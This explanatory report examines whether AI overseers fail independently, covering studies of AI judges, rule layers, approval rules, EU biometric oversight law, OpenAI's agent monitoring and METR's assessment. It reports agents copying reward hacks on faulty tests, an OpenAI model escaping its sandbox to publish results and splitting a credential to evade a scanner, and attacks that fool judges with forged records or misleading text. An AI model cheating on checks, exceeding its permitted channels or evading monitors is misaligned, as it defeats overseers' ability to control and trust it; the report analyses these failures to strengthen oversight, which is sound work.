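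Mistakes in an answer key could also create overlap. If the official answer is wrong, good models may all give the right one and be marked wrong, which would make overlap appear to grow with accuracy. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this using 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. The models' errors correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme items. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possibly wrong, and leaving those items out changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. Answer-key mistakes might matter more on the leaderboards that Kim and Goel used.

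Another possible explanation is that some items are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee argued about software. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed and found that it explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, or 13.5% with finer categories. Goel and colleagues also found only slightly more overlap on harder questions. However, human disagreement wouldn't reveal which items are hard for every language model but easy for people, and such items can exist. Another language model would probably miss them too, while a person might catch them.

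The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Kohli's panel included GPT-4o, Amazon's included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the family-preference study used models from 2024. Current models make fewer of the errors these tests measure, and the leaderboard studies suggest that the remaining errors may be more alike. The correlation of 0.39 may therefore not apply to the models a company uses today.

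The tests also differ from overseeing an agent. In most of them, a model reads a short, fixed item and gives a verdict. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output. But an AI judge that can run tests or look up a supplier's records might find evidence that the agent never saw.

Judges that look things up can also share a faulty source. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) modelled three reviewers, two of whom had to approve an action. Without a shared fault, unsafe actions got through in at most about 1% of cases. When the reviewers shared a corrupted input or a faulty tool, the rate was between 82% and 99.6%, depending on the fault. These high rates largely reflect how easily each fault fooled a single modelled reviewer, so they illustrate the danger but don't estimate how common it is. A test based on fixed questions wouldn't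 detect a shared source, because the sharing depends on how the company connects its judges to its data.

### When agents see each other's work

The models discussed so far worked separately, but AI agents that share files and messages can also influence each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied *reward hacking*, which means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told them not to write code just to pass that test and to report a task they couldn't complete.

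Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the OpenAI models that Vaid tested became more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times.

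Rejecting the cheat didn't fully stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. They may have copied it because it was the only code they had seen that passed the faulty test. Acceptance made copying much more likely, though. When the cheat had been accepted, 96% of agents copied it, and this fell to 68% when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

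Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would put more cheating agents near each other even without copying, so the experiments that changed only what an agent saw are better evidence that agents influence each other.

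Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially early on. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether a cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% if it showed that the cheat had been accepted. In the large networks, warnings kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The agents that copied cheats were doing the work, not overseeing it, so applying the results to teams of AI overseers is an inference, though a plausible one if the overseers share a log of past decisions. An AI judge that sees other judges accept an unverified change of bank account might treat this as permission to accept the next one. To reduce this risk and keep the benefit of warnings, a company could collect each judge's verdict separately,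 then show any objections to all the judges before it releases the payment.

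## Which checks on an AI agent's actions fail separately?

A second AI judge often adds little, because it tends to miss the same bad actions as the first. A company could instead add an overseer that uses a different method or looks at different evidence. The usual checks before an AI agent acts already mix methods, combining a rule layer, AI judges and sometimes a person. But *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda, lists whether these layers fail independently enough as a key unanswered question.

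### A rule layer and a judge, or two judges

Yang tested this on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, including commands that would destroy data or expose passwords. According to the labels, an overseer should block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about the other 180. The rule layer was a set of 174 text patterns. The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Every overseer received only the action's text.

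| | Each misses | Both miss, if errors were unrelated | Both actually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Opus missed 59 bad actions. Haiku caught 30 of them and the rule layer caught 52, even though the rule layer missed more bad actions overall than Haiku did.

Yang converts such results into *multiplication-equivalent layers*, the number of overseers with unrelated errors that would together miss as much as the real stack does:

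n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates (for two overseers, the square root of their product). For Haiku and Opus, g is simply 0.1054, so n = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 = 1.32. The second judge is worth about a third of an independent one. For the rule layer and Opus, g is about 0.119 and n = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 = 2.06, so the two overseers are worth slightly more than two independent layers.

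This measure comes directly from the count of joint misses, whereas the effective number of votes comes from correlations between pairs. But it doesn't measure how good the overseers are. If two overseers each missed 90% of bad actions and their errors were independent, they would count as two layers and still let 81% through.

The pattern held for every pair. If a miss is any bad action that an overseer fails to block outright, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer with any one judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together missed 19 bad actions, 17 of which the rule layer caught. The rule layer and one judge together missed 7 to 14.

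Using judges from different developers helped little. Two Claude models together were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers, and GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude model was worth 1.34 to 1.44. The difference may come from how Yang collected GPT-5.5's verdicts. Yang later tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers when paired with each of the other four.

The judges' misses overlap partly because some actions are harder to judge than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures. Yang estimates that difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the joint misses beyond those expected if the judges failed independently. The estimate depends on the measure used, and Yang says the exact share can't be determined from the data.

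The results also don't prove that the rule layer and the judges err independently. Yang registered a statistical test of independence before collecting most of the verdicts, and none of the four pairs passed it, mainly because there was too little data to rule out a moderate association. In addition, no one was trying to get past the overseers. Someone who had studied the rule layer's patterns could word a harmful command to avoid them all.

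### Why a more accurate overseer can add less

Companies usually choose an overseer by its accuracy when it works alone. In Yang's data, that accuracy was a poor guide to how much the overseer would add to a stack. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but added nothing to a stack that already had three judges, because at least one of the judges had caught each of the additional actions.

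A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of bad actions by itself but still caught two or three of those that each group of three judges missed. The full rule layer caught 17 to 28 of the actions each group missed, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. To find out what a new overseer would add, a company should therefore test it on the bad actions its current overseers miss.

A judge's miss rate can also change without the company noticing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them, and for 36 of those the only sign of the switch was a field in the log. Miss rates can differ a lot between versions. Sonnet 5 missed 95 bad actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 or 38, depending on how Yang submitted the actions. The judges overlapped about as much in each collection, so the overlap seems more stable than any individual miss rate.

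### When a judge asks for a person

Yang's overseers could also return "review", which left the decision to a person. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 bad actions, and the other overseers for 2 to 17. If a review counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed only 1.4% of bad actions and was by far the most accurate overseer. If it counts as a miss, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8%, close to Opus's 10.9%.

Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether reviews counted as catches, and GPT-5.5 looked better each time they did. For example, counting reviews, GPT-5.5 caught 21 bad actions that had got past all three Claude judges, but it blocked only 13 of them and referred the other eight to a person.

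The study had no human reviewer. If a reviewer stopped 80% of the bad actions that GPT-5.5 referred, the judge and reviewer together would miss about 3.1%. If the reviewer approved nearly everything, they would miss close to 9.8%. A company can't score a judge that often refers cases until it knows how well the reviewer handles them.

### Dangers nobody has written rules for

The rule layer missed about 6% of bad actions in each of the two collections its developers had used to improve it, but 46 of 87 (53%) in a third collection, about cloud services and infrastructure. Even if its errors are unrelated to a judge's, a rule layer with that miss rate lets through about half of the bad actions the judge misses. On these cases, adding the rule layer to a judge had no clear advantage over adding a second judge.

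Yang also ran the rule layer and the three Claude judges on 558 pieces of risky code from another team. The rule layer missed 77% and the judges missed 60% to 73%. The rule layer's errors were about halfway between independence from a judge's errors and complete overlap with them, while the judges' errors were much closer to complete overlap with each other. Pairing a judge with a rule layer still seems better than pairing it with another judge, but the miss rates in Yang's main results probably multiplied almost perfectly only because someone had written rules for the dangers being tested.

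A difference in method may also matter less than it seems. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on an older open-weight model by trying to get harmful answers from it. The safeguards included text filters, classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and a separate model that classified requests and answers. The separate model cut the success rate of the main attack from 74% to 3%. Another safeguard lowered it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference.

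Safeguards that stop almost nothing will fail on the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not distinguish the overlap in failures for any pair of safeguards from the overlap between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. The safeguards' separate results implied that the whole stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

### Giving the judges different records

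Yang's overseers all read the same text, so a convincing lie in that text could mislead them all. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, varied the evidence instead. An AI agent proposed payments to fictional suppliers, and twelve AI judges checked each payment. Each judge compared it with one of three records: the invoice e-mail, the supplier's entry in the company's accounting system, or the supplier's online portal. The judges ran on four small open-weight models, with three judges per model, one for each record. All twelve also saw the agent's written justification for the payment.

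Zanolini tried to mislead the judges into approving frauds and blocking correct payments by falsifying a record or by adding misleading text to a record or the justification. After a first study, Zanolini registered new predictions and tested them on new payments. In 99.9% of 3,120 attempted frauds, either no judge approved the fraud or all the judges that did had read the same record.

This result follows partly from the experiment's design, because only the readers of a falsified record could see the falsification. But the design did not guarantee two of the findings. Falsified records fooled readers running all four models, so using different models gave no protection. Misleading text in the justification, which every judge read, never reliably persuaded any judge to approve a fraud. Three leading models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, showed the same pattern in a smaller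 test without registered predictions.

Getting correct payments blocked was much easier. The most effective texts in the justification turned 8 to 10 of the twelve small judges against a correct payment, whichever record they read. The three leading models ignored such texts.

A simple vote can't handle both kinds of attack. A falsified record can mislead all four judges who read it, so a vote must require at least five approvals to stop the fraud. But when a misleading text turns 8 to 10 judges against a correct payment, only two to four still approve it. Zanolini therefore counts records instead of votes. A payment goes through if the judges who approve it have read at least two different records between them. This rule blocks a payment approved only by the four readers of a forged invoice, but still allows one approved by just two judges who read different records.

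| Approval rule | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Approval from readers of at least two records | 0.9% |
| Best weighted vote | 7.4% |
| Best fixed number of approvals | 33% |
| Majority | 57% |

The weighted vote gave more weight to judges that had been accurate on other payments. It let through about 0.1% of frauds, as did the two-record rule, but it blocked more correct payments. Nearly all the correct payments in this test came with an attempt to get them blocked, so these percentages don't predict what a company would see on an ordinary day.

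The advantage also depends on some judges being easy to mislead. With Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as judges, the two-record rule and several voting rules approved no frauds and blocked no correct payments. Requiring every judge to approve blocked 31% of correct payments, because a judge that reads a falsified record rejects a correct payment that doesn't match it.

Judges can also reject correct payments. Opus 5.5 rejected 30% of them when the invoice e-mail contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering, while three other models rejected none. Under the two-record rule, those payments could still go through if the readers of the other two records approved them.

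### The prediction that failed

Zanolini also predicted that at least one approval rule could stop every fraud and pass every correct payment under all the measured attacks. Let M be the set of all the judges, A any set that one attack can fool into approving a fraud, and R any set that another attack can fool into blocking a correct payment. Such a rule exists only if

A ∪ R ≠ M for every A and R.

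For each pair of attacks, at least one judge must resist both. Suppose instead that a forged invoice could fool every judge that still approves a correct payment. The company would then see the same approvals for a fraudulent payment as for a correct one, and no rule based on those approvals could tell the two apart.

One misleading text broke this condition by making ten of the twelve judges reject at least half of the correct payments it came with. The other two judges both read the invoice. Zanolini had stated in advance that this outcome would count as a negative result, and reported it as one. For these twelve judges, no approval rule works against every measured attack.

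Adding a rule layer that compared each payment with the accounting record solved the problem. Persuasive text had no effect on this layer. Under the same attack, the rule layer and the two invoice readers still approved the correct payments, so the approvals covered both the accounting record and the invoice. Zanolini had preregistered this thirteen-member version as a secondary test. The condition held for every measured attack, and the two-record rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

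A rule layer can make the wrong decision if the record it checks is wrong. An attacker who falsified the accounting record and got every AI judge to reject a correct payment would block that payment. By Zanolini's reasoning, withstanding that attack requires three overseers that text can't persuade, each with its own independent record.

Hiding the agent's justification from the judges is a simpler protection, and it resembles an independent check. When Zanolini did this, the misleading texts in the justification naturally stopped working. The judges also rejected few correct payments, at most 6.7% for any model, so they could evidently do this job without the agent's explanation.

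### What to vary for which action

Changing only the model has the least support of the three ways to make overseers differ. In Yang's study, judges from different developers overlapped almost as much as judges from the same one, and in Zanolini's, a forged record fooled both small and leading models. A company can still gain from choosing a better model, since the leading models ignored texts that made the small ones block correct payments.

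Good evidence supports using different methods to check commands and other technical actions that are dangerous in recognisable ways. A pattern can flag a command that deletes a database, and a judge can detect a harmful purpose that no pattern describes. But using different methods doesn't help when both overseers rely on the same false information, as they did with the forged letter about a supplier's bank account.

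Changing the evidence is the better-supported approach for payments. Zanolini expects it to work for other actions that a company can check against records the requester doesn't control, such as refunds, purchases, changes of bank details and grants of access. Nobody has tested this yet, and the payment results come from one set of invented cases.

The records also have to be independent of each other. In the forged-letter example, the altered supplier file and the fraudster's invoice show the same wrong account number, so the payment would pass a rule that requires any two records to agree. Zanolini says sources fed by the same upstream source count as one. The company would therefore have to count the invoice and the altered file as one record and check another, such as the supplier's portal.

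Zanolini concedes that if all three records were tables with the same fields, three rule layers could compare them without an AI judge. Companies need judges because many invoices arrive as e-mails, and because a payment can match every record and still be a duplicate. A message to a customer or a clause in a contract may have no fields to compare and no outside record to check it against. Neither study tested such actions, so there is little evidence about which overseers would fail separately on them.

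Overseers can sometimes monitor the reasoning an AI agent writes as it works, as well as its actions. This second channel is becoming less dependable, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Protections inside the AI system

Developers also train AI systems to behave safely, and they can combine several techniques in case one fails. As with overseers, this helps only to the extent that the techniques don't fail together, so Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that researchers should ask which techniques share weaknesses.

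They compare seven alignment techniques, which are meant to make AI systems act as people intend, against seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling to accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
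- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could make it fail |
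|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly | All except cost and collusion |
| AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI rates the answers using written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to do better than its supervisor | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except deception, with cost unclear |
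| Representation engineering | Developers find and change internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own | Cost, with capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the results | Cost, generalisation |

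The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training, but they share five of the seven conditions, so combining them would protect less than combining three independent techniques. Debate and representation engineering clearly share only one condition, generalisation, so Dung and Mai consider them a promising pair. However, they know of no demonstration of debate in training a highly capable general system, and it isn't clear that the two techniques are compatible.

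Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiment. Some entries in their table are debatable. For example, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in their discussion of the technique that it may be prone to both.

A shared condition makes two techniques more likely to fail together but doesn't make it certain, just as hard invoices make clerks more likely to miss the same errors. If early deception made each technique fail half the time, and their failures were otherwise unrelated, both would fail in a quarter of the cases where it occurred.

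Researchers can test some of these overlaps experimentally. Dung and Mai cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues showing that three standard training methods together could fail to remove a planted behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. Researchers could plant many such flaws, apply each technique separately, and count how often two techniques leave the same flaw in place. They could then compare that count with the number expected if the failures were unrelated, as Yang did for the rule layer and the judges.

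## Where are second checks on AI required, and are they independent?

### A rule for biometric matches

Under the European Union's AI Act, an organisation may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with faces in a database. The rule is in Article 14(5), which the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out in full. Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Either can prevent action by refusing to confirm the match, so this is an "any objection blocks" rule. The supplier must build the safeguard into the system or specify it for the customer to carry out.

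The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in those fields could lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so this exception can remove the second person in some of the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. A stadium that used face recognition to spot banned fans couldn't use the exception.

The Act's *Recital 73*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that the rule exists because a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person identified. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. Under the recital, the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and having the system automatically log each person's verification could be enough.

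The rule does not apply yet, so nobody can observe how it works as a legal duty. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment postponed the date for biometric systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

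### What "separately" leaves open

Suppose the stadium's software matches a visitor to a photograph of a banned fan, with a high similarity score. The operator looks at the two pictures and the score, and confirms the match. A colleague at the next desk, who knows this, looks at the same pictures and score and confirms it too. Have two people verified the match separately?

The wording alone probably allows the second person to know the first one's verdict, since neither the article nor the recital forbids this. Each person has still made a verification, and the log shows both. "Separately" seems to exclude a joint verification in which one person compares the pictures and the other just agrees. But a court or regulator could read the word more strictly and require an independent check.

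Even the stricter reading would secure only one of the three kinds of independence. The recital allows both people to come from the same organisation, so they may share a manager who wants quick decisions. Both can also rely on the same picture, so they may make the same mistakes.

Shared evidence is a particular problem with face recognition because the software searches a database for the faces most similar to the one on camera. When it picks the wrong person, that person usually looks a lot like the right one, so the officers get the false matches that are hardest to reject. If each officer wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches and their errors were unrelated, both would confirm the same false match 4% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.5, this would rise to 12%.

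The second officer also has a cost, because the stadium will fail to act on a correct match if either officer rejects it.

Hiding the score and the first verdict from the second officer would prevent priming, but it wouldn't make a blurred picture clearer. The stadium could also give the second officer other evidence, such as the visitor's ticket or identity document. The Act permits both measures but doesn't clearly require either.

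The closest evidence from other fields is discouraging. In Skitka's simulated flights, adding a second crew member did not significantly change how often people followed a wrong instruction from the automation. An officer who confirms a false match makes roughly the same error. In Sydney, almost all of nurses' second checks were primed, even though policy explicitly required independent ones. A rule that only requires checks to be made "separately" will probably produce many primed checks too.

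### Planning for overseers who fail

People tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human oversees it, according to research that Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, described on the institute's podcast. That trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. Logging a second reviewer's name could make the problem worse by giving managers more confidence in matches that nobody has examined carefully.

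Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that organisations should design human oversight of AI with the expectation that overseers will sometimes fail. The idea comes from democracies, which build institutions that can cope with incompetent or dishonest officials.

An organisation could apply this to biometric matches by duplicating the verification, rotating the pairs of officers, and separating the people who verify matches from those who act on them. A second verification can catch a momentary lapse. Rotation makes it harder for an officer to get used to relying on one careful colleague. An officer who isn't responsible for removing banned fans has less reason to want a match to be correct. But none of these measures helps when two people look alike, so the organisation would still need other evidence.

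Laux also mentioned the risk of a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish. A human overseer can absorb the blame for a failure of the technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Two officers who confirm a false match based on the software's evidence could both be blamed for its error.

### Checklists or experiments?

An organisation can easily prove that two people confirmed a match, but it is much harder to prove that their confirmation was worth anything. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches.

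An auditor using a checklist asks whether the overseer has been trained, knows that people tend to trust automation too much, and has a working stop button. Checklist audits are cheap and easy to repeat. But in Laux's example, an employer hands the overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks the box for instruction. To find out whether the instruction worked, the employer would have to test the overseer afterwards.

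Langer and colleagues suggest testing human oversight by having people oversee a system for a set period and recording whether they notice its errors, intervene when they should, and override bad decisions correctly. An organisation could also compare several ways of arranging the oversight. The researchers warn that such studies need time and expertise, that results from one workplace may not apply in another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them after the software or staff change. They therefore suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the checklist leaves doubt.

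Their paper is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. The compromise is also weak because a checklist can produce a clear but wrong answer. Two trained officers, two log entries and a working stop button would pass most checklists and give the auditor no reason to investigate further, even if the second officer approved whatever the first one did.

The most useful test of a two-person rule would plant many false matches among real ones and record each officer's verdict. Suppose the first officer wrongly confirms 20 of 100 planted matches and the second catches 8 of those 20. This suggests that the second officer catches 40% of the first's misses, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. A small organisation would struggle to get a much more precise estimate, so it would make sense for suppliers or regulators to run larger tests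 that many organisations could use.

Someone also has to decide what result is good enough. Langer and colleagues point out that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choices afterwards. European and international bodies are working on such standards. Laux said the international standard on human oversight was not near completion, and attributed the delay of the Act's oversight rules to the lack of standards.

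### What OpenAI says it does

AI developers also use agents inside their own companies, and some have described how they monitor these agents. OpenAI's published accounts show that its monitoring system changed quickly during 2026.

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (March 2026) reported that a monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the actions and written reasoning of the company's coding agents, then sent suspicious cases to people. The monitor worked after a session had ended, so it could help OpenAI investigate a harmful action but not prevent it.

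By July, OpenAI had a reason to want a faster check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. During one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the restricted environment it ran in), then published the results on GitHub.

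In another case, a scanner blocked the model because it detected a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them later, so the credential never passed through the scanner in one piece. According to OpenAI, each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome. This is a common-cause failure for any set of overseers that examines one action at a time, so adding more of them wouldn't help much.

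OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. Because this gives the overseer different evidence, it should be more likely to catch problems that earlier checks missed than a second review of the same action would be. But the user who makes the decision also asked for the work and probably wants it finished. One person's approval would not be enough under Article 14(5).

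To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is some evidence that the safeguards help, but OpenAI gives no counts, and the model didn't necessarily misbehave again in each replay. The company had also designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so new kinds of misbehaviour could be harder to catch.

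OpenAI's severity ratings also involve some judgement. One low-severity case was a command that would have forcibly shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. Another company might have based its rating on what the command could have done.

In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers followed by a human response. The automated layers are, in order, probes on the model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. The probes work differently from a model that reads text, so they may catch cases the reviewer misses. The other three layers may be more alike.

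The protection that four layers give depends on how they pass cases on. Suppose each layer would catch 90% of bad actions, and their misses are unrelated. If any layer can alert a person directly, only 1 bad action in 10,000 gets past all four. But if each layer sees only what the previous one flagged, only the 66% of bad actions that all four flag reach a person. The second arrangement reduces false alarms but cannot catch what the first layer missed. Numbered layers that end in an investigation look more like the second arrangement, though a real system can mix the two.

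Audits of traffic that the monitors did not flag can reveal what such a chain misses. OpenAI says its evaluations of the system include audits of current internal traffic, simulated attacks and tests on recorded incidents. Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside testers had already found weaknesses in the monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July.

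OpenAI has also made it easier to act on an objection. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is designed to stop the models if it fails, much as the railway signals around Gothenburg turn red when two programs disagree. The system gives overseers what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, but it doesn't make them more likely to notice a problem.

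All of these checks take place inside OpenAI, which also builds the agents, chooses the monitors and decides how much to spend on them. In March, the monitor ran on one of OpenAI's own models. The person who reviews a flagged case normally knows that a monitor has flagged it, so the review is a primed check. The layers differ somewhat in method and evidence, but OpenAI would have to measure how far their errors overlap.

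### An outside assessor

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each company which non-public facts it could publish, and then wrote the public report. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

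METR doesn't depend on the companies for money. It says it is funded by donations, and its fundraising page rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. But METR does depend on the companies for the model access its evaluations require, and they can withhold that access.

The pilot agreements reflected this dependence. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR pointed out redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

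METR is unusually frank about how the relationship affected its work. It says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It stands by its conclusions but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

A company's right to withdraw quietly from an assessment matters even if no company uses it. If one with a bad result withdrew from a future assessment, the report would cover only the remaining companies, and readers might think the industry safer than it is. Publishing the list of participants at the start would be a simple remedy.

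METR meets much of the IEEE definition of independence that NASA uses, but companies control its access, which limits what it can test. The assessment wasn't independent in the narrower sense either, because METR relied partly on what the companies told it about their own monitoring. If a company was wrong about how many of its agents it monitored, METR could repeat the mistake.

METR reduced this risk by collecting its own evidence, including its own evaluations of the models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR therefore thinks current models, whose written reasoning can be monitored,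 would find it very hard to do the same.

An evaluator's freedom to publish can vary between projects. In June, a month after the pilot report, METR (2026) published a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This time, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR still reported detecting more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. So the approval requirement didn't keep out every unflattering result, but readers can't tell whether it kept out others.

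### Who can stop a model?

OpenAI controlled its long-running model, so it could pause it. OpenAI also decided what the model had to pass before access resumed. An outside assessor can put pressure on a company by publishing a report, but publishing alone doesn't force the company to stop. METR did not tie its pilot to the release of any model, so no model had to pass it before release.

Such assessments are worth separating from releases because a check just before public release can come too late. OpenAI's model escaped its sandbox while only the company's own staff were using it. METR argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of one model on its release. METR has also reviewed companies' own risk assessments, including one by Anthropic. A reviewer who starts from the company's conclusion is making a primed check,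 whereas in the pilot METR formed its own conclusion.

The outside tests at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses, which is evidence that outsiders can detect problems. The results don't show how many of these weaknesses the companies' own staff had missed, or whether finding them prevented any harm. A company could measure what its own staff miss by having an inside team and an outside team test the same monitors without seeing each other's results.

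Comparing the two lists would also give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both teams had missed. Suppose the inside team finds 20 weaknesses, the outside team finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The outside team has found 6 of the inside team's 20, or 30%. If its 15 are also 30% of all weaknesses, there are about 50 in total. The teams have found 29 different ones, so about 21 remain. If some weaknesses are hard for everyone to find, the two lists will overlap more, and the real number remaining will be higher than 21.

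## How many checks are worth their cost?

Where no law requires a second check, an organisation has to decide for itself whether to pay for one. A new check is worth adding if the harm it prevents would cost more than the check, including the delay and the extra false alarms that come with it:

H·L·(M₀ − M₁) > N·(c + d) + F·k.

- **H:** the number of harmful actions a month among those the new check would examine
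- **L:** the average loss when a harmful action goes through
- **M₀:** the share of harmful actions that get past the existing checks
- **M₁:** the share that would still get through with the new check in place
- **N:** the number of actions the new check examines in a month
- **c:** the price of examining one action
- **d:** the cost of the delay to one action
- **F:** the number of good actions that the new check blocks and the existing checks would have allowed
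- **k:** the cost of sorting out one of those false alarms

M₀ and M₁ are joint miss rates for the whole set of overseers. If people work less carefully once there is a second check, M₁ goes up, so the formula already allows for social loafing.

### A second check on 100,000 actions

Suppose an AI agent proposes 100,000 actions a month, of which 100 are harmful and would each cost the company $20,000 if carried out. The existing check misses 10% of these, so ten get through and the company loses $200,000 a month. A perfect second check would prevent that loss, so a second check is worth paying at most $2 per action for.

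The company could add an AI check that also misses 10% of harmful actions. If its errors are unrelated to those of the existing check, only one harmful action gets through and the company saves $180,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the two checks together miss 5.5% of harmful actions and the company saves $90,000. At $0.50 an action, the AI check costs $50,000, so it is worth its cost in both cases, leaving aside false alarms and delay.

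When two checks have the same miss rate m, the reduction in misses simplifies to

M₀ − M₁ = m(1 − m)(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the error correlation. The saving in the example is therefore $180,000 × (1 − ρ), and the new check stops paying for itself when ρ reaches about 0.72.

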